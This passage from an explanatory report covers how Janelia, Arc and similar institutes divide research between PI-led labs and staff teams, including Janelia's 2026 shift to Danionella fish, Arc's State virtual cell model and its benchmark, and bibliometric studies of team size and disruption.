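The total is about 52 years of work, so fifty proofreaders, each trained for at least two months, could finish in roughly a year. Starting with the largest pieces produces a rough map early, which the team can refine for as long as the improvement is worth the money. Some checks would cost more than any funder would pay. Examining even a tenth of the expected 100 million connections by hand would have taken another 50 years of work, so Plaza proposed checking samples and using them to retrain the software.

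The next big map was the central nervous system of a male fly, both brain and nerve cord, which Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* announced in October 2025. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, 125 million connections. FlyEM ran the process, Google divided the images into pieces, and teams at Janelia and Cambridge proofread and labelled the neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at 44 years. At 1,760 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron. The total is close to Plaza's forecast, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same steps, and the fly had many more neurons than his minimum.

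When Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the finished work, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in *Cell* in September 2026, Janelia credited eight of its labs, its scientific computing staff, FlyEM and a pipeline support team. Neuroscientists can now compare male and female fruit flies and look for the neurons behind differences in mating and aggression. They can also trace a route from the eyes to the legs in one dataset. Before, they had to find and test such circuits one at a time.

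Teams at separate institutions can also make such a map. Researchers at Princeton and Cambridge, for example, published a full connectome of a female fly's brain in 2024. FlyEM's advantage is that it can repeat the work, because it has refined one process for more than a decade. It has already imaged a female fly's whole central nervous system and started to reconstruct it.

### The drift back to ordinary labs

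Janelia now has many more staff groups than its founders intended. The menu on its *Male CNS Connectome* page lists 49 labs and ten project teams, which cover subjects from fly neurons to the insides of cells. The labs remain the core, but they have needed more management than the founders expected.

Rubin and O'Shea report that, unless managers push back, the campus gradually drifts towards a conventional institute. Groups concentrate on sustaining successful programmes and documenting individual achievements, and they take fewer risks and collaborate less. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, because nearly everyone at Janelia will need a job elsewhere, and a scientist who has helped to open up a field naturally wants to stay in it and enjoy the rewards. Careful hiring helps, because the managers found that they could seldom change how people liked to work once they had arrived.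 Janelia's performance reviews also recognise contributions to other people's projects, but this did not stop the drift.

Their remedy, announced in 2019, was to close whole research areas, each after 15 years. Janelia would eventually run three areas at a time, replace one every five years, and grow from about 45 group leaders to 60. It would choose new areas by open competition. Universities would take up a successful area, so Janelia would no longer be needed there, and Janelia should give up on any area that had failed after 15 years. Rubin and O'Shea favoured a fixed term because they thought no one could tell at the time that an area had passed its peak. The limit would not apply to toolmaking or to computation and theory, because every area would need them.

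Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces flexible behaviour, began in 2019. 4D Cellular Physiology, which studies how cells work together in organs and tissues, followed in 2022. On the announced schedule, the first would have run until about 2034 and the second until about 2037. People moved to Janelia for these programmes, including one of the first recruits to 4D Cellular Physiology, who had been an assistant professor at Boston University. In 2022 Janelia planned to hire seven more group leaders for that area.

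### The change of direction in 2026

In June 2026 Janelia announced two new projects, one on a small transparent fish called *Danionella* and one on an AI tool for research. McMurray (2026) reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, that Janelia would also close both 15-year programmes and phase out rodent research. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience was then seven years old and 4D Cellular Physiology was four.

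*Danionella* appeals to neuroscientists because an adult has see-through skin and no top to its skull, so they can watch the whole brain at work under a microscope. Zebrafish, the usual choice, are transparent only as larvae, when they have about 80,000 neurons and a limited range of behaviour. An adult *Danionella* has about 650,000 neurons, roughly four times as many as the male fly. Janelia wants to record all of them while the fish swims freely, which nobody can yet do, and to map every connection in its brain. Whole-brain recordings produce far too much data for people to analyse alone, so the AI tool is meant to help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the data.

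According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on *Danionella* to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, about as many people as the Allen Institute had on its Observatory in 2016. Janelia will triple its space for fish to 6,000 square feet and add thousands of tanks. For now, it will use its fly and larval zebrafish research to develop the technology. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, told McMurray that it was too early to say whether those animals would eventually be phased out like the rodents.

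Six to eight rodent labs, about one in seven of Janelia's labs, must wind down. Janelia offered some other labs the option to change their focus to fit the new projects. The leaders of the rodent labs have about three years to finish their work and find new posts, and each will receive an additional $1 million in transition funding. If this comes on top of the transitional support that Rubin and O'Shea described in 2019, it is generous by the standards of research jobs. If it replaces that support, a junior group leader will leave with less than the $1.5 million that Janelia offered in 2019 to people who failed their ten-year review. HHMI's funding for scientists at other institutions does not change.

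Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, gave the deletion test as his reason. He called the investigators in both programmes "first-rate" but said their work would have happened without Janelia. The campus began working on neural circuits and better microscopes in 2006 because, as he remembers it, no one else was. Now many others study the mouse brain, including the Allen Institute and the International Brain Laboratory, both of which can collect more data than a group leader with four scientists. Philippe Mourrain, a Stanford professor who works with *Danionella*, agreed that neuroscience already focuses too much on the mouse. Kenneth Miller, a theorist at Columbia University with no stake in the fish, thought Janelia had probably picked the right animal for studying how a nervous system produces behaviour.

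The scientists who have to leave say Janelia broke its promise to them. It had recruited people to do slow, risky work without worrying about frequent papers, and had barred them from applying for outside money. A group leader in Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience told McMurray that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken," and said that four or five years was long enough to set up the experiments but too short to turn them into papers that other employers would recognise. These scientists must now compete for ordinary jobs against candidates who have spent those years publishing and winning early-career grants. A scientist in 4D Cellular Physiology said that HHMI could no longer be trusted, because it might change its mind at any moment.

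Both spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and two people are too few to show how common their views are. But their complaint about careers follows from Janelia's rules. A group leader who arrived in 2022 could now stay until about 2029, which is seven years instead of a possible ten. The last three years will be the hardest, since few postdocs will want to join a lab that is about to close.

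Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, raised a different objection. He said that spending this much on a niche topic of uncertain value was hard to take when money for neuroscience is so scarce. Rubin's answer is that Janelia should use its large resources for things that others are not doing. This would be more convincing if Janelia's leaders had let either programme run long enough to be judged. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea wrote that it would take another decade for the importance of Janelia's first tools and resources to become clear, though these were already up to 12 years old.

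The way the decision was made also fits poorly with how Janelia describes itself. Janelia's *Our Model* gives HHMI's motto, "People Not Projects", and favors self-assembled teams over projects imposed from the top. Managers chose the fish, and their choice surprised even the small community of scientists who already study it. But the founders had warned that only pressure from management would keep Janelia unusual, and this decision is an example of that pressure.

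### Redirecting a lab and redirecting a team

Janelia can give a project team a new task without replacing the people in it. FlyEM moved from mapping half a fly's brain to mapping the whole nervous system of a male, and then to a female. GENIE moved from calcium sensors to sensors for glutamate and GABA. It kept improving the two sensors it presented in 2025 after the leaders of the labs that invented them had left Janelia. Much of what FlyEM's staff know about preparing tissue and correcting software should also be useful for mapping a fish, although their knowledge of fly anatomy will not be.

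Neither team has yet faced a change as great as the one Janelia has asked of its rodent labs. FlyEM has always mapped flies, and GENIE has always built sensors. Janelia's list of project teams includes MouseLight, which traces neurons through the mouse brain. What happens to its staff, who have no tenure either, will be a fairer test. McMurray's report covers group leaders but not the postdocs, technicians and animal-care staff who work with rodents.

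A group leader is harder to redirect than a team because her own research question, her skill with a particular animal and her reputation all tie her to one line of work. If a mouse lab switched to fish in its fourth year, it would have to start again, and its leader would have even less to show her next employer. Changing the direction of the rodent labs therefore means replacing people, which takes three years.

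Six to eight payments of $1 million come to only about 5% or 6% of one year's operating budget, if the $130 million figure in an undated Janelia flyer is still about right. The unfinished experiments and the damage to recruitment are larger losses. Janelia offers neither tenure nor the chance to win outside grants, so candidates have to rely on its word about how long their support will last. Universities make fewer promises of this kind.

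One weakness of a flexible team is that everyone on it can be wrong together. If the fish turns out to be a poor choice, 100 people will have spent years on it, whereas 49 labs with different questions are unlikely to all fail at once. Labs also produce the ideas that teams later scale up. GENIE's sensors began as lab prototypes. Before Janelia decided to build a programme around *Danionella*, it had a small lab, led by Chie Satou, studying how the fish behaves, and a handful of other people working on it.

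The new programme will probably need both structures. A wiring diagram of the fish is a job for a team like FlyEM, as even Engert would probably agree. Working out how a brain produces a behaviour has no such definite end product, so it will need people with their own questions and enough time to pursue them. Erin O'Shea, HHMI's president, told NPR that she would be ecstatic to understand just one complex behaviour, such as schooling, in ten years, which is longer than either of the programmes Janelia is closing has had.

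## How does Arc divide work between labs and technology centers?

Arc planned for both labs and staff teams, whereas Janelia added staff teams to its labs over time. Arc's technology centers have since taken on two large institute-wide projects, so Arc now does part of its work much as the Allen Institute does.

### Labs that choose their own questions

Arc had four labs in the winter of 2022–23 and wanted about 15, according to the Arc Institute's *Building Arc's scientific community*. In autumn 2025 it had 14, of which nine belonged to core investigators, three to Science Fellows and two to university professors in residence (Arc Institute, 2025).

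Arc recruits core investigators in broad fields, such as immunology or neurobiology, and funds them eight years ahead. The Arc Institute explained in its founding statement that few university scientists can take on slow or shared projects, because they need grants, grants depend on prominent papers, and careers depend on personal credit for those papers. Eight years of funding removes the need to win grants.

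It does not remove them all. Core investigators can also hold a post at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). John Pluvinage, a neurologist who became the ninth core investigator in October 2025, is an assistant professor at UCSF and will presumably need papers for promotion there. But the second post can also provide security that Janelia's group leaders lack, because an investigator with tenure at a partner university would still have a job if Arc changed direction.

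Science Fellows run their own labs without first doing a postdoc. They start within two years of finishing a doctorate, stay for five years and can employ up to four people, according to *Arc's Scientific Community*. That makes a fellow's lab about the size of an average Janelia lab. One fellow, Maya Arce, finished her PhD at UCSF and opened a lab in September 2025 to study how combinations of genetic variants affect the risk of autoimmune disease. When it launched the scheme, Arc promised each fellow a core investigator as a mentor and training in management, lab finances and grant writing. Arc spares its scientists from writing grants, but fellows will need the skill if they move to a university.

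Arc also funds scientists who don't move to Palo Alto. In 2025, it chose seven university professors as Innovation Investigators. Each receives $1 million over five years that isn't tied to a set project, and can use the technology centers.

### Five centers with their own budgets

The Arc Institute's *Technologies drive scientific progress*, written while Arc was still hiring the first heads of the centers, sets out five fields.

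| Center | What its staff develop |
|---|---|
| Genome engineering | Tools that edit or silence genes, and large experiments that use them |
| Multi-omics | Ways to measure DNA, RNA and proteins together, often one cell at a time |
| Cellular models | Human cells and small lab-grown tissues that imitate disease |
| Mammalian models | Animals that reproduce human disease better than ordinary lab mice |
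| Computational | Software, data analysis and models that predict how cells behave |

The plan gave each center a senior director and 10 to 20 scientists in permanent posts. Arc would also give the director a research budget for developing technology. This budget is the main difference from a core facility, because it lets a center spend a year improving a method that no lab has asked for.

Some centers also contain a core facility, which Arc meant to keep distinct from the rest of the center because requests from the labs could otherwise easily take up all of the staff's time. In the multi-omics center, for example, Miles Duncan's group now runs the sequencing machines for labs and institute projects, while Po-Yuan Tung's group develops new ways to measure single cells.

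Arc justifies the centers by pointing to work that it calls "often unfundable in academic labs". For example, if five groups have each published a way to silence a gene, someone should test all five on the same cells, find out why some fail and improve the best. But reviewers and journals reward new discoveries, which this work does not produce, so it is hard to build a university career on it. Companies do it well, but often far from the scientists who know what the tool is for, and some of the know-how is lost when a method passes from a university to a company.

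Arc gives no figures on how often funders turn such work down, but the slow refinement of calcium sensors supports the argument. Universities and older institutes do produce excellent tools. Alexander Dobin, who leads Arc's bioinformatics group, developed STAR, a standard program for processing RNA data, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Yusuf Roohani, who leads machine learning at Arc, built an earlier model of how cells respond to genetic changes during his PhD at Stanford. The weakness Arc identifies is less in inventing tools than in retaining people to keep improving them.

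Arc has mostly found those people in industry. Nine of the 11 leaders named in the Arc Institute's *Arc Technology Centers* have worked for companies, including several that make instruments for studying single cells.

### From partner to "driving force"

In its founding statement, Arc said it expected questions from the labs to be a key inspiration for the centers' work. The centers would "partner with" core investigators, whom Arc called the "lifeblood" of its curiosity-driven research. Arc now describes the centers as the "driving force behind our two Institute Initiatives", one on virtual cells and one on Alzheimer's disease.

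The Alzheimer's initiative aims to identify the genes, pathways and environmental factors that drive the disease, then develop drug candidates that act on them. Staff grow three-dimensional models of the human brain from several types of cell and systematically change genes in them to work out cause and effect. No single center could do all of this. In its advertisement for a *Senior Director, Cellular Models Technology Center*, Arc sought someone to build a group of about 15, run all the initiative's cell-model work and coordinate with the genome engineering, functional genomics, multi-omics and computational staff. The new head would also work with PIs, but the center's first task came from the initiative.

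The early plan left room for this by promising that the centers would provide "intellectual and creative leadership" for the institute's research, well beyond supplying tools. The main change is that Arc has given the centers a shared goal. A lab that wants a better way to silence genes can decide when the method is good enough for its experiment, but mapping Alzheimer's disease requires the institute to set priorities for five centers over many years, which calls for managers and milestones.

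The centers still help individual labs, but a core investigator whose question falls outside both initiatives now needs time from staff who have large targets of their own. Competition for their time will probably grow as the initiatives do.

### Who made State?

State, the first model from the Virtual Cell Initiative, is an example of how the labs and the staff divide a large project. Arc defines a virtual cell as an AI model that predicts how a cell will respond to a perturbation, which is a change such as a drug or a silenced gene. If the predictions were good enough, scientists could search by computer for perturbations that turn a diseased cell into a healthy one, and test only the best candidates in the lab.

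The goal belongs to the institute, but several scientists had reached it separately. Hani Goodarzi, a core investigator since 2023, wrote code for a virtual cell as a graduate student, but it didn't work, he recalls in the Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigator, Hani Goodarzi, on his decades-long quest*. Roohani was trying to make models that could guide experiments when Arc approached him with the same idea. Two of Arc's three founders, Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu, are also core investigators, and Konermann is executive director. PIs therefore had a large part in setting the goal.

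Arc trained State on 167 million unperturbed cells and more than 100 million perturbed ones, from 70 cell contexts, according to the Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. The perturbed cells are more valuable because changing a gene and watching what happens can show cause and effect. Goodarzi compares training on more unperturbed cells to training a language model on ever more Shakespeare, since after a million T cells, one more adds very little.

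Most of the perturbed cells came from outside Arc. According to the Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025), the company Tahoe Therapeutics had made a dataset of 100 million cells covering 60,000 combinations of drug and cell across 50 cancer cell lines. For unperturbed cells, Arc built AI agents that find public datasets and reprocess them all in the same way. The first version of this collection covered more than 200 million cells from 21 species. Arc therefore contributed to the training data mainly by collecting and standardising other people's measurements.

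This kind of experiment destroys each cell to read it, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. The State model therefore compares groups of cells. One part of the model converts a cell's raw readings into a position on a map, where similar cells sit close together and differences between laboratories matter less. The other part predicts how a group will move across the map after a perturbation.

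*Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (Adduri, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) has 27 authors. Thirteen list Arc as their only affiliation, 13 list Arc and a university, and one lists only Stanford. Six of the 27 share senior authorship, of whom three are core investigators (Goodarzi, Hsu and Konermann) and three are staff (Dobin, Roohani and Dave Burke, the chief technology officer). An ordinary lab's paper would have one or perhaps two senior authors, who would be PIs.

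Arc's experimenters did more of the work on the dataset that Arc uses to judge such models. In *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, Roohani, Dobin and colleagues describe how they made the first version in 2025. They chose a line of human embryonic stem cells because it differs from the cancer cells that dominate public data, so a model could not succeed by remembering similar examples. They tested three commercial chemistries for reading gene activity on matched cells and picked the one that gave the most detail. They then ran a preliminary screen to measure how strongly the cells reacted to the loss of each of many genes, and used the results to select 300 genes, some with dramatic effects and some with almost none.

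For the full experiment, they used a virus to give each cell instructions for silencing one gene. They finished with about 300,000 cells, or 1,000 per gene. In 83% of the cells, the target gene's activity had fallen by more than 80%. They released the data on 150 genes for training, used 50 genes for a public leaderboard and kept 100 for the final test. This account has 21 authors, including core investigators and group leaders from the genome engineering, multi-omics and computational centers.

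Arc said universities neglect this kind of unglamorous comparison of methods. Repeating it has been useful because the first test had a flaw. One of its three measures was the average error across all genes, on which almost every entry did worse than a crude guess based on averages. The rules did not penalize scores below that baseline, so the leading teams ignored the measure and concentrated on the other two. Arc kept the rules unchanged during the competition and added a second prize, judged on seven measures. According to the Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the 2026 competition moved to six measures and a much harder task, predicting responses in six cell lines with no training data from any of them.

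### How good is the model?

On Tahoe's data, State was 50% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different perturbations, and twice as accurate at finding the genes whose activity had changed. The Arc Institute believed State was the first model to beat simple linear methods consistently.

The competition's results were less favorable. More than 1,200 teams submitted entries in 2025, and the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models of this type did not yet outperform naive baselines on every measure. The winners, from BioMap Research, had found the same thing and fed simple averages from the training data into their model. The competition used different cells and measures from the State tests, so the two results are compatible, but they show how much a model's performance against baselines depends on the test.

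Roohani cautions in the Arc Institute's *Yusuf Roohani, Arc's Associate Director of Machine Learning, on designing the architecture* that State mostly represents how cells behave, and that predicting a response is not the same as knowing which experiment to do next. He also expects combinations of genes to need new data, because 20,000 genes make a vast number of pairs and most would show nothing interesting.

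Arc plans to generate much more data itself. The Audacious Project, a group of donors that works through the conference organisation TED, has agreed to fund the next stage. Arc says the centers will run more than a billion single-cell experiments, staff will train new versions of State on the results, and the labs will test the predictions experimentally. Alzheimer's disease will be the main test case. At 1,000 cells per gene, a billion cells would be enough to silence each of the roughly 20,000 human genes in 50 types of cell. Arc has also sought to hire a scientist to lead data generation in more than 50 cancer cell lines.

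Under this plan, the centers make the product first and the labs then test whether it is right, which reverses the usual order at Janelia. This arrangement suits the labs' strengths, since a postdoc could publish a surprising failure of the model as a discovery. It also makes the initiative depend on core investigators, whom nobody can order to take part.

### How far is Arc still PI-led?

Arc's labs are as PI-led as those at any institute in this comparison. Core investigators choose their own topics. Janelia closed labs to make room for its fish project, but Arc was growing and could add its initiatives without doing so. An institute with a fixed budget would have had to take the money from other work.

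By headcount, however, labs probably make up less than half of Arc's 400 or more staff. Nine core labs of 10 to 20 people would have 90 to 180 in total, three fellows with full teams would add 15, and the professors in residence have two more labs. Arc is also within one lab of its original target, so unless it raises the target, most further growth will come from the centers, the initiatives and administration.

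The initiatives are harder to classify. Core investigators helped to set the goal and share the credit for State, but staff manage much of the work, and their role may be growing. *Stack*, a follow-up model that predicts responses in cell types for which it has no perturbation data, has no core investigator among its authors. Arc has also advertised for a machine-learning leader to recruit six scientists and engineers, design new kinds of models and help decide which data the experimenters collect. The job is close to a PI's, except that the institute has already chosen the research question.

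Arc's labs are therefore PI-led, but its largest projects are only partly so. PIs who are also founders have great influence over those projects, but a core investigator without a management role may have no more say than a senior staff member.

### What the first five years cannot show

Arc opened in 2021, and it is too early to judge several of its promises. Goodarzi would judge a virtual cell by whether biologists come to use it routinely and trust its predictions, as they do with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. He compares the current stage to GPT-1, OpenAI's first and very limited language model. The Alzheimer's initiative is further from its goal, because even a good drug candidate would need years of trials. Arc's home page lists four early achievements, which include State but nothing specific to Alzheimer's disease.

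It is also unclear how much of the virtual cell work would pass Janelia's deletion test. Tahoe made the largest dataset behind State, and Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, won the 2026 challenge with a model that it says drew on a "Billion Cell Atlas". Companies would evidently build virtual cells without Arc. They have less reason to pay for a public test on which their rivals might beat them, so Arc's benchmark may be harder to replace than its model.

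The labs are just as hard to judge. The first Science Fellows started in 2023, so their terms end in about 2028, and three people are too few to show whether skipping a postdoc works. The earliest eight-year terms for core investigators run until about 2029, so Arc will not have to decide before then whether to renew one who used the freedom well but found little.

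## What does research on team size and staffing show about results?

Arc is too young to judge by its results, but sociologists have studied team size in older research. Databases record who wrote tens of millions of papers and which papers they cited, so researchers can compare the work of small and large teams. The best-known finding, from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), is that small teams tend to displace earlier ideas, while large teams tend to develop them. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Other researchers have disputed the finding, most recently in October 2026.

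In this research, a "team" means the people named on a paper. A PI with three students counts as a team of four, and so do four staff scientists who run a pipeline.

### How the disruption index works

Citation counts may not distinguish a paper that opens a new field from one that perfects an old one, so Wu and colleagues used an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had devised for patents. The index is based on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the work that led to it. The paper has probably replaced that work if they cite only the paper, and probably extended it if they cite both.

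To score a paper, the researchers count three groups of later papers:

- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The disruption index is then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

The disruption index, D, runs from −1, for a paper that purely develops earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. Suppose 6 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 2 cite both, and 2 cite its references but not the paper. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4, which is very high, because most papers score close to zero.

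Wu and colleagues use two physics papers to illustrate high and low disruption scores. A paper that launched the theory of self-organised criticality scores 0.86, since most later authors cite it alone. A paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier, scores −0.58, because authors nearly always cite it together with Bose, Einstein and others. Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for that work, so a low score does not mean a minor result. As a further check, the researchers asked 20 scholars to nominate disruptive and developing papers. The disruptive papers averaged 0.215 and the developing papers −0.011.

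Across the whole dataset, disruption fell with each additional author. The most disruptive 5% of papers included 8.6% of single-author papers and 1.4% of ten-author papers. Ten-author papers were 50% more likely to be among the most cited, but they mostly developed ideas that were already prominent. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

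To check whether the pattern arose because different people or subjects attract different sizes of team, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author, allowing for year and field. Disruption still fell as teams grew. They suggest that large teams are more sensitive to failure because they need a steady supply of money and success to keep going. They still concluded that science needs both large and small teams.

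### Long reference lists and lost ones

Critics have focused on the index because a paper's score can change even if its discovery stays the same. The table repeats the example above, changing only the reference list.

| Version of the same paper | n_i | n_j | n_k | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference list | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Its authors add some popular references, which 40 other papers also cite | 6 | 2 | 42 | 0.08 |
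| Two of the six papers that cited it alone turn out to cite an added reference too | 4 | 4 | 42 | 0 |
| The database has lost the original list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows show the effect of citation inflation, which Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) describe in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Scientists publish more papers each year and cite more work in each one, so the number of citations doubles about every 14 years. An average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. This growth pushes disruption scores towards zero. Teams have grown over the same decades, so scores would fall as team size rose even if the two were unrelated.

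Petersen and colleagues compared two article formats in the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some articles in a longer, online-only format. Editors handled both formats alike, and the articles had similar citation counts and numbers of authors, but the longer ones had 39% more references. The longer articles' disruption scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. When the researchers controlled for references and citations in 7.8 million papers, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between papers with 2 authors and those with 25 was only 0.09 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary), which they considered noise.

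In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations only from the first five years, when a small team's paper may not yet have been widely noticed. Using the same model, they also found a positive relationship between team size and disruption at five years, but it turned negative once they counted ten years or more. They checked this on a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005, scoring each after five years and again after twenty. If they are right, an institute that reviews its labs after five years, as Janelia does, will see little of small teams' success at disruptive work.

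The last row of the table shows a different problem. A paper with no recorded references scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anybody cites it, since n_j and n_k must both be zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, raised this objection to a related 2023 claim by Park, Leahey and Funk that science as a whole had become less disruptive since 1945. A fault in charting software had hidden nearly a million papers with a score of 1 from one of the published graphs, though they remained in the analysis. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers that a database listed without references and found that 93 did have some.

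Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains in the critics' own data after every such paper is removed. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critique had a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption* (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

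That exchange was about change over time, but lost references could also distort the comparison of team sizes. Single-author papers tend to have the shortest reference lists, and editorials and book reviews usually have one author. A database with many such items would make solo authors look more original than they are.

### How big is the effect?

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the disagreement over the effect of team size by using only papers whose references were all in the database. Of 8.6 million papers from 2000 to 2005, 187,103 qualified, and further exclusions left 108,322. On these papers, Wu and colleagues' method still produced a negative effect, and Petersen and colleagues' method still produced a very small positive one.

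The two models differed in several ways at once, so Leibel and Bornmann ran all 320 combinations of the disputed choices. Of these, 222 gave a clear negative effect, 38 a clear positive one and 60 neither. They then discarded the choices they thought indefensible, such as counting only five years of citations or failing to compare each author with their own other papers. Of the 60 models left, 58 showed a clear negative effect and none a clear positive one.

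However, the effect was tiny. Even in the model with the largest effect, each additional author lowered a paper's score by less than 2% of a standard deviation. On average across the 60 models, going from two authors to seven changed the score by about 5%, while the gap between a typical author and one at the threshold of the most disruptive tenth was 30%. This suggests that for funders who want disruptive work, whom they support matters much more than how many people work together. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of progress.

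The researchers could not settle whether to adjust for the length of the reference list. If long lists merely distort the index, a fair comparison has to remove their influence. But someone with a new idea may have little to cite. The physicist Jorge Hirsch cited only six works when he proposed the h-index, now a standard measure of a scientist's output. If small teams write short lists because their ideas are new, adjusting for length removes part of what the researchers want to measure. Half of their 60 models adjust for it.

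About 80% of the papers in this sample are in biology or medicine. This is a weakness in a study of science as a whole, but it makes the result more relevant to the Allen Institute, Janelia and Arc. The result is much less informative about AI. Engineering made up 1% of the sample, and in the original study engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the pattern. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, which Wu and colleagues' database did not cover.

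### The dispute in October 2026

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, re-examined the relationship between team size and disruption in 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until the lists were about as long as those of single-author papers. Measured disruption then rose with team size. Deleting references changes which earlier work a paper appears to build on, so they presented the result as a diagnosis of the disruption index rather than proof about teams.

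Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the results, so a longer reference list no longer automatically lowers the score. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To test the index, they measured how often it and the old one ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one, using six collections of celebrated papers that included work by Nobel and Turing Award winners. The new index did so at least 94% of the time in every collection, while the old one ranged from 26% to 79%. Chance would give 50%.

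Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that the new index can hardly detect development. It scores the Bose–Einstein paper at 0.61. They examined 511 Nobel-winning papers, and of the 107 with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

The reason is arithmetical. Suppose 100 later papers cite a discovery, and one of its references has only 20 citations. At most 20 papers can cite both, so the score against that reference cannot fall below (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones pull the average up. This may explain why the new index identifies prizewinning papers so well, since they usually have far more citations than most of the work they cite. Papers by larger teams also tend to have more citations, so the index may partly measure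 how famous a paper is.

Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with reference lists of the same length. At 20, 30 and 40 references, papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. Citation inflation alone does not easily explain this. Leibel and Bornmann's work is more independent, because Wu co-wrote the original study and both replies. Their findings support Wu's view of the effect's direction but his critics' view of its importance.

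### Who leads and who supports

Size may matter less than how a team divides its work. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 statements in which authors declare what each of them did. The statements came from four journals, and the tasks in them fell into groups. Some people led by conceiving, designing, supervising or writing. Others supported them, for example by collecting and analysing data or commenting on drafts.

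For each paper, the researchers calculated a lead ratio, the share of authors who took a leading role. If a PI and a postdoc planned and wrote a paper while three others ran the experiments, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4, which is about the average. A ratio of 1 describes a completely flat team. Most papers don't state what each author did, so the researchers trained a program to predict authors' roles from information such as career age and past publications, then applied it to 16.4 million papers. The estimates are rough, with a correlation of 0.66 between the predicted ratios and those based on declared roles.

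Flat teams produced more unusual combinations of topics and were less likely to develop existing ideas. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. In hierarchical teams, the leaders published more and the supporting members less. These patterns held when the same person moved between flat and hierarchical teams of the same size. Only the finding about development relies on the disputed index. Xu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. A leader with routine work to do may recruit more helpers.

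The study is more useful for deciding how to run a staff-scientist team or a PI-led lab than for choosing between them, because both can be hierarchical. Pipelines separate planning from execution by design, which seems to count against them. But a lab whose PI conceives everything and whose trainees carry it out is hierarchical too, and it may have a lower ratio than a staff team whose engineers, biologists and programmers design their own steps. Janelia's founders wanted group leaders to work at the bench, which blurs the division between leading and supporting but doesn't necessarily make a lab flat.

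Fewer studies examine the mix of staff within labs. *Bringing the Lab Back In*, by Annamaria Conti and Christopher Liu (2015), relates each lab's membership to its publications in the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1966 to 2000. Larger labs published more, and postdocs who had won their own fellowships added more than postdocs without outside funding. Fellowship committees presumably choose strong candidates, so the money itself may explain little of the difference. Professors at one elite university ran all the labs, so the study cannot show how a staff-run team would have performed, though it can help a PI decide whom to hire.

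### Patient funding

A third group of studies concerns the terms of scientists' funding. The best-known, *Incentives and Creativity* by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), compares 73 biologists whom HHMI, Janelia's funder, began to support at their universities in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on ordinary National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants. HHMI funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants were shorter and tied to specific projects.

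The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any from before their appointment, as one would expect of people who take more risks. Statistical matching cannot make the groups identical, because HHMI chooses its scientists carefully and its support brings extra money and prestige as well as patience.

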